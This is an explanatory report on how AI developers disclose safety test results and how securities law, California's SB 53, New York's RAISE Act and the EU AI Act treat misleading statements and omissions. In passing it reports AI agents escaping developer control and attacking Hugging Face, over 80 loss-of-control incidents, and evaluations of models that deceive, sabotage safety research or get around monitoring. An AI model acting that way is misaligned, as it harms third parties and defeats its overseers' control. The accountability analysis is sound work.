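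Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six METR employees have office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or practices. It can insist on redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing what they cover.

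These terms remove the veto that applied to METR's reviews earlier in the year. They may also help the team learn of results that outsiders have never heard of. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. An evaluator who sits near the engineers is more likely to hear about a second round of tests than one who receives a finished draft. However, the team works separately from the rest of METR, so a METR researcher on another project could not use what it learns.

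Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. Those on the lowest of its three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, is on that tier. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Until it does, a favourable review from SecureBio will be weaker evidence than an equally favourable review from METR's team, since Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one.

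OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises their tasks. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the length of that work as six weeks.

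Apollo will send six people to OpenAI for four months to examine four claims about subversion. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that their access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and that they can speak only to employees OpenAI selects, though Apollo may suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. That promise rules out the most obvious kind of selective presentation, but it will be hard to check because much unfavourable information is also commercially sensitive. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence that Apollo publishes.

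thezvi welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors but argued that the pilot fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. When OpenAI announced the agreements, the assessors' reports were still to come. Apollo did secure one protection for its readers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement that it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. It can therefore tell readers whether it looked for a particular danger and found nothing, or never had permission to look.

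## When the law treats a true statement as misleading

A company can break the law by misleading people with true statements. American securities law has some of the most detailed rules on this, because investors, like readers of system cards, have to rely on documents that companies write about themselves. California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws that apply similar ideas to AI developers.

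### Half-truths and silence

Rule 10b-5(b), a federal regulation, covers statements made in connection with buying or selling securities such as shares. It prohibits making untrue statements of material fact and leaving out a material fact if the omission makes the other statements misleading.

In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, meaning that it would significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. The Court applied this test to Rule 10b-5 in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) and added that the importance of a possible event depends on both its probability and its size. Suppose a test result raised the estimated chance of an accident killing 10,000 people from one in a million to one in 10,000. The accident would still be very unlikely,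 but the expected number of deaths would rise from 0.01 to 1, and most people would consider the result important.

The rule does not cover silence, which was the issue in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). A subsidiary of Macquarie stored a heavy fuel oil that is about 3% sulphur. In 2016, a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for ships' fuel, to apply by 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018, Macquarie announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%. Moab, an investor, sued, arguing that another regulation had required Macquarie to disclose known trends likely to affect its income.

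The Court ruled unanimously that breaking such a duty is not enough for an investor's claim under Rule 10b-5(b). The investor must also show that the omission made something the company did say misleading. Half-truths "state the truth only so far as it goes" and leave out a critical qualification. In the opinion's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth if he tells his parents he had dessert, but not if he says nothing.

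This is narrower than the everyday inference from silence that Grice and Mill described. Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"* quotes the Court's definition of a pure omission as saying nothing in circumstances that give no "particular meaning to that silence". Moab argued that Macquarie's silence did have a meaning, because investors know that companies must disclose such trends and will assume there are none if a company mentions none. The Court rejected this argument because the rule refers to "statements made". A reasonable inference from a missing section may therefore have no legal effect under this rule.

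Other rules do punish silence. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 creates liability for omitting a legally required material fact from a registration statement, the document a company files before selling securities to the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also enforce its own disclosure rules without showing that anyone told a half-truth.

### Honest opinions and correct accounts

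Many of the most important sentences in a safety report are opinions, such as "we believe the risk is very low". The Supreme Court addressed statements of opinion in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug companies were legal. The federal government later sued, alleging that some of the drug companies' payments to Omnicare were kickbacks, and investors claimed that Omnicare had misled them.

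The Court held that an honest opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Such an opinion can still mislead by omission, because readers assume the company has a reasonable basis for it. If a company wrote that it believed its conduct was lawful, but had never consulted a lawyer or had ignored its lawyers' advice to the contrary, the sentence could be sincere and still misleading. The company doesn't have to disclose every fact against its opinion. It can protect itself by explaining the basis for the opinion or how tentative it is.

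A developer that says it believes a model is safe likewise suggests that it has investigated in a way that fits the seriousness of the claim.

The law can also treat a report as misleading even if it follows a reporting standard. In *United States v. Simon* (1969), a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of three accountants over the 1962 accounts of Continental Vending, a maker of vending machines. Continental had lent millions of dollars to an affiliated company. A footnote mentioned the loan and the collateral, but not that the affiliate had passed money on to Continental's president, that he couldn't repay it, or that most of the collateral consisted of securities in Continental itself.

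Eight expert accountants testified that the footnote was consistent with generally accepted accounting principles. The trial judge told the jury that this evidence was very persuasive but not necessarily conclusive, and that the critical test was whether the accounts as a whole fairly presented the company's finances. The appeals court agreed. Because the case was criminal, the prosecution also had to prove that the accountants on trial had acted knowingly. But the reasoning also applies to a system card that meets every criterion in STREAM and still leaves readers with a false impression.

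### The wording of SB 53

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) is the most directly relevant American law in force for AI developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, to take effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It forbids a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models", or about how it manages that risk. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations.

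Stricter rules apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting their affiliates. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and not mislead people about whether they are following it.

The ban exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The developer must meet both conditions, and honest carelessness, which Saul called negligent misleading, would fail the second.

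The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The invented card that reported 6 of 40 cyberattack tasks might therefore fall outside the ban if the main danger was that criminals would direct the model step by step.

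Large developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, which can be a system card. The report must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the unredacted text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information it removed and why.

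A large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although the ban on misleading statements covers them too. Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late changes added the good-faith exception, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, and kept assessments of models used inside the company out of the public reports. Developers instead send the state confidential summaries of those assessments.

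### Three reassuring tests and a missing fourth

Suppose that a large developer publishes this passage in an invented system card:

> We tested whether the model could help people make biological weapons. Its scores for virology knowledge, laboratory troubleshooting and planning were all below our alert level. We believe releasing it poses no catastrophic risk.

The developer also ran a fourth test, in which beginners used the model to plan a complete procedure, and the result exceeded the alert level. The card doesn't mention this test. The three published scores are accurate, and the developer sincerely holds the belief stated in the card's last sentence.

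SB 53 refers to misleading statements but not to omissions, so the attorney general would have to show that the missing test makes the published sentences misleading. If a court followed the reasoning in *Macquarie*, this part of the case would be fairly strong. The passage opens by describing what the developer set out to test, so readers would naturally take the three scores as the outcome. They would also take the opinion at the end to imply that nothing in the developer's files seriously contradicts it. But a California court interpreting a state law on AI need not follow federal cases about investors.

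The court would then have to decide whether the statement was *materially* misleading. SB 53 doesn't define "materially" or specify whose judgment counts. An investor, a hospital buying software and a biosecurity researcher might all find different facts important. With the likelihood ratios from the 20-test example, a reader who starts at even odds will be about 77% confident that the model is safe after three reassuring results, and about 46% confident once she learns of the fourth. A fact that changes her answer from "probably safe" to "slightly more likely dangerous" would be hard to call immaterial. A fourth score just over the alert level on an unreliable test would be less clearly material.

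The developer's best defence might be the good-faith exception. The people who wrote the card might not have known about the fourth test because another team ran it. They would have acted in good faith, but a court might find it unreasonable for a large company to publish a safety claim without asking its own teams for their results. Alternatively, the staff might have thought the fourth test was faulty. That explanation would be more convincing if they had checked the three reassuring tests just as carefully. SB 53 does not specify whose good faith counts in a company with thousands of employees, or which side must prove it.

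The attorney general could also bring a second claim, which may be simpler. If the developer ran the fourth test under its framework, SB 53 required it to summarise the result, and leaving it out would be a failure to publish a compliant report. The state could bring this claim even if the card contained no statement about biology. The good-faith exception applies only to the ban on misleading statements, so on the plain wording an honest mistake would not be a defence here, though it might reduce the penalty.

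That claim would depend on what the developer's framework covers. If the framework promised only the three published tests and a research team ran the fourth out of curiosity, the developer might have had no duty to report it. The duty to summarise also gives the developer a lot of discretion. "Most of our results were below the alert level" might count as a summary of all four tests, but it would be a half-truth if the exception was the test that mattered most.

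If the developer thought the fourth result was too dangerous to publish, it could redact that result, but it would normally have to mark the redaction and give a reason.

The law can't be enforced unless the attorney general learns about the test. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company, but not if they go to a journalist. An auditor with access to the test log might also find the result, depending on the criteria for Illinois's audits, which start in 2028.

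Even the maximum penalty is uncertain, because SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations. The passage could count as one misleading statement or three. At $1 million per violation, one violation would cost a company with $10 billion in annual revenue 0.01% of that revenue.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* compared early versions of the California and New York bills and found much in common. Both required reports of serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

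Unlike SB 53, the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited false or materially misleading omissions as well as statements in the documents it required. The state would therefore not have had to show that leaving out a test made a statement misleading. But the bill covered only developers who misled people knowingly. If the developer that wrote the invented card had never heard of the fourth test, it could have broken SB 53 by being careless, but it probably would not have broken New York's bill.

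Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amendments brought much of it closer to California's law. The June wording is therefore more useful as an example of how to draft such a rule than as a guide to what developers must do when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the agreement Hochul announced, the state's attorney general can sue large developers that fail to submit required reports or make false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

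The European Union's AI Act covers omissions more directly, but only in what companies tell the regulator. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models that intentionally or negligently supply "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The article applies from 2 August 2026 to companies that offer such models in the EU, wherever they are based. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

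The word "incomplete" would cover the missing fourth test if the Commission had asked for every biology result and the developer had sent three. If the Commission had asked only for a copy of the system card, the developer could have answered completely without revealing the test. This part of Article 101 would not directly protect public readers of the card, though they might benefit if the Commission acted on what it learned.

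### Whether liability rewards saying less

A developer can avoid making misleading statements by saying less. Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised this objection to the law's ban on misleading statements. One thought that the ban gives AI companies an incentive "to avoid talking about catastrophic risk". Another added that keeping quiet in interviews and blog posts is probably safer still.

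The objection has some force, because SB 53's ban extends beyond official reports to interviews, blog posts and testimony, most of which are voluntary. A cautious lawyer might advise Anthropic against publishing another alignment section as open as the one in its Claude 4 card.

However, large developers cannot stay completely silent, because they must publish the results of their risk assessments when they release a model, and a blank section could itself break the law. The good-faith exception also protects a company that shares a preliminary finding with honest caveats. *Omnicare* similarly suggests explaining the basis for an opinion instead of withholding it.

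This reply works only for information that developers must report, and they have considerable control over what that includes. A developer writes its own framework, so it can promise fewer assessments and then report all of them. SB 53 encourages further disclosure but doesn't require it.

The duty to report incidents has gaps too. If an incident causes no death, injury or catastrophic damage, a developer has to report it to the state only if a model used deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents met those conditions. Even if it did, the public would not see OpenAI's report to the state, because such reports are exempt from California's public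 records law.

OpenAI has since called for SB 53 to be stronger, according to Mission Local, which also reported in September 2026 that state lawmakers found it "unclear" whether AI companies were following state law.

### The Midas Project's allegation

The first public dispute about SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the framework required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

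OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. It also said that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that OpenAI's internal experts had confirmed this. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability.

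Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the framework ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company couldn't be sure its new model lacked the ability.

Their main complaint is that OpenAI broke its own framework, which SB 53 treats as a separate violation from making misleading statements. The good-faith exception could protect OpenAI's statements that it complied, if its interpretation of the framework was honest and reasonable, but it would not apply to any failure to comply. The dispute also shows how a vague framework can help a developer, since it is easier to truthfully claim compliance with a rule that has several plausible meanings. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

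### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general told the company in a letter dated 3 August 2026 that it might have broken consumer-protection and other laws. They asked OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack, including any internal investigations and anything relating to its public statements. Investigators could use these records to compare what OpenAI knew with what it told the public.

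On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while its safeguards were inadequate and it was breaking its own policies. The title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53.

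California's Unfair Competition Law, which is older than SB 53, has advantages for a case about misleading statements. The state doesn't have to show that the statements concerned a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. The law also covers true advertising that is likely to deceive, as California's Supreme Court confirmed in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a case about Nike's public statements on conditions in its suppliers' factories. The penalty is lower, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to reach the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

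Most of the allegations are about assurances that Bonta considers untrue, but one comes closer to selective presentation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

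Bonta's own use of the larger number could also give a false impression. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he described the attack and added that "this was only one of 80 known incidents". A reader might well imagine 80 attacks on other companies. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were incidents OpenAI itself had reported, not separately confirmed cyberattacks.

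OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It described its response to the attack as "extensive and transparent" and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. No court had ruled on Bonta's claims when he filed the case.

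The gap between 27 and 80 does not by itself prove that OpenAI misled anyone. A court would need to know whether OpenAI presented the 27 as a complete list or as examples, when it learned of the others, and whether both counts used the same definition of losing control. If OpenAI had called the list complete while knowing of more than 80 incidents that met the same definition, its statement would have been false. If it had described 27 real incidents accurately and let readers assume there were no more, the court would have to decide whether that was a half-truth.
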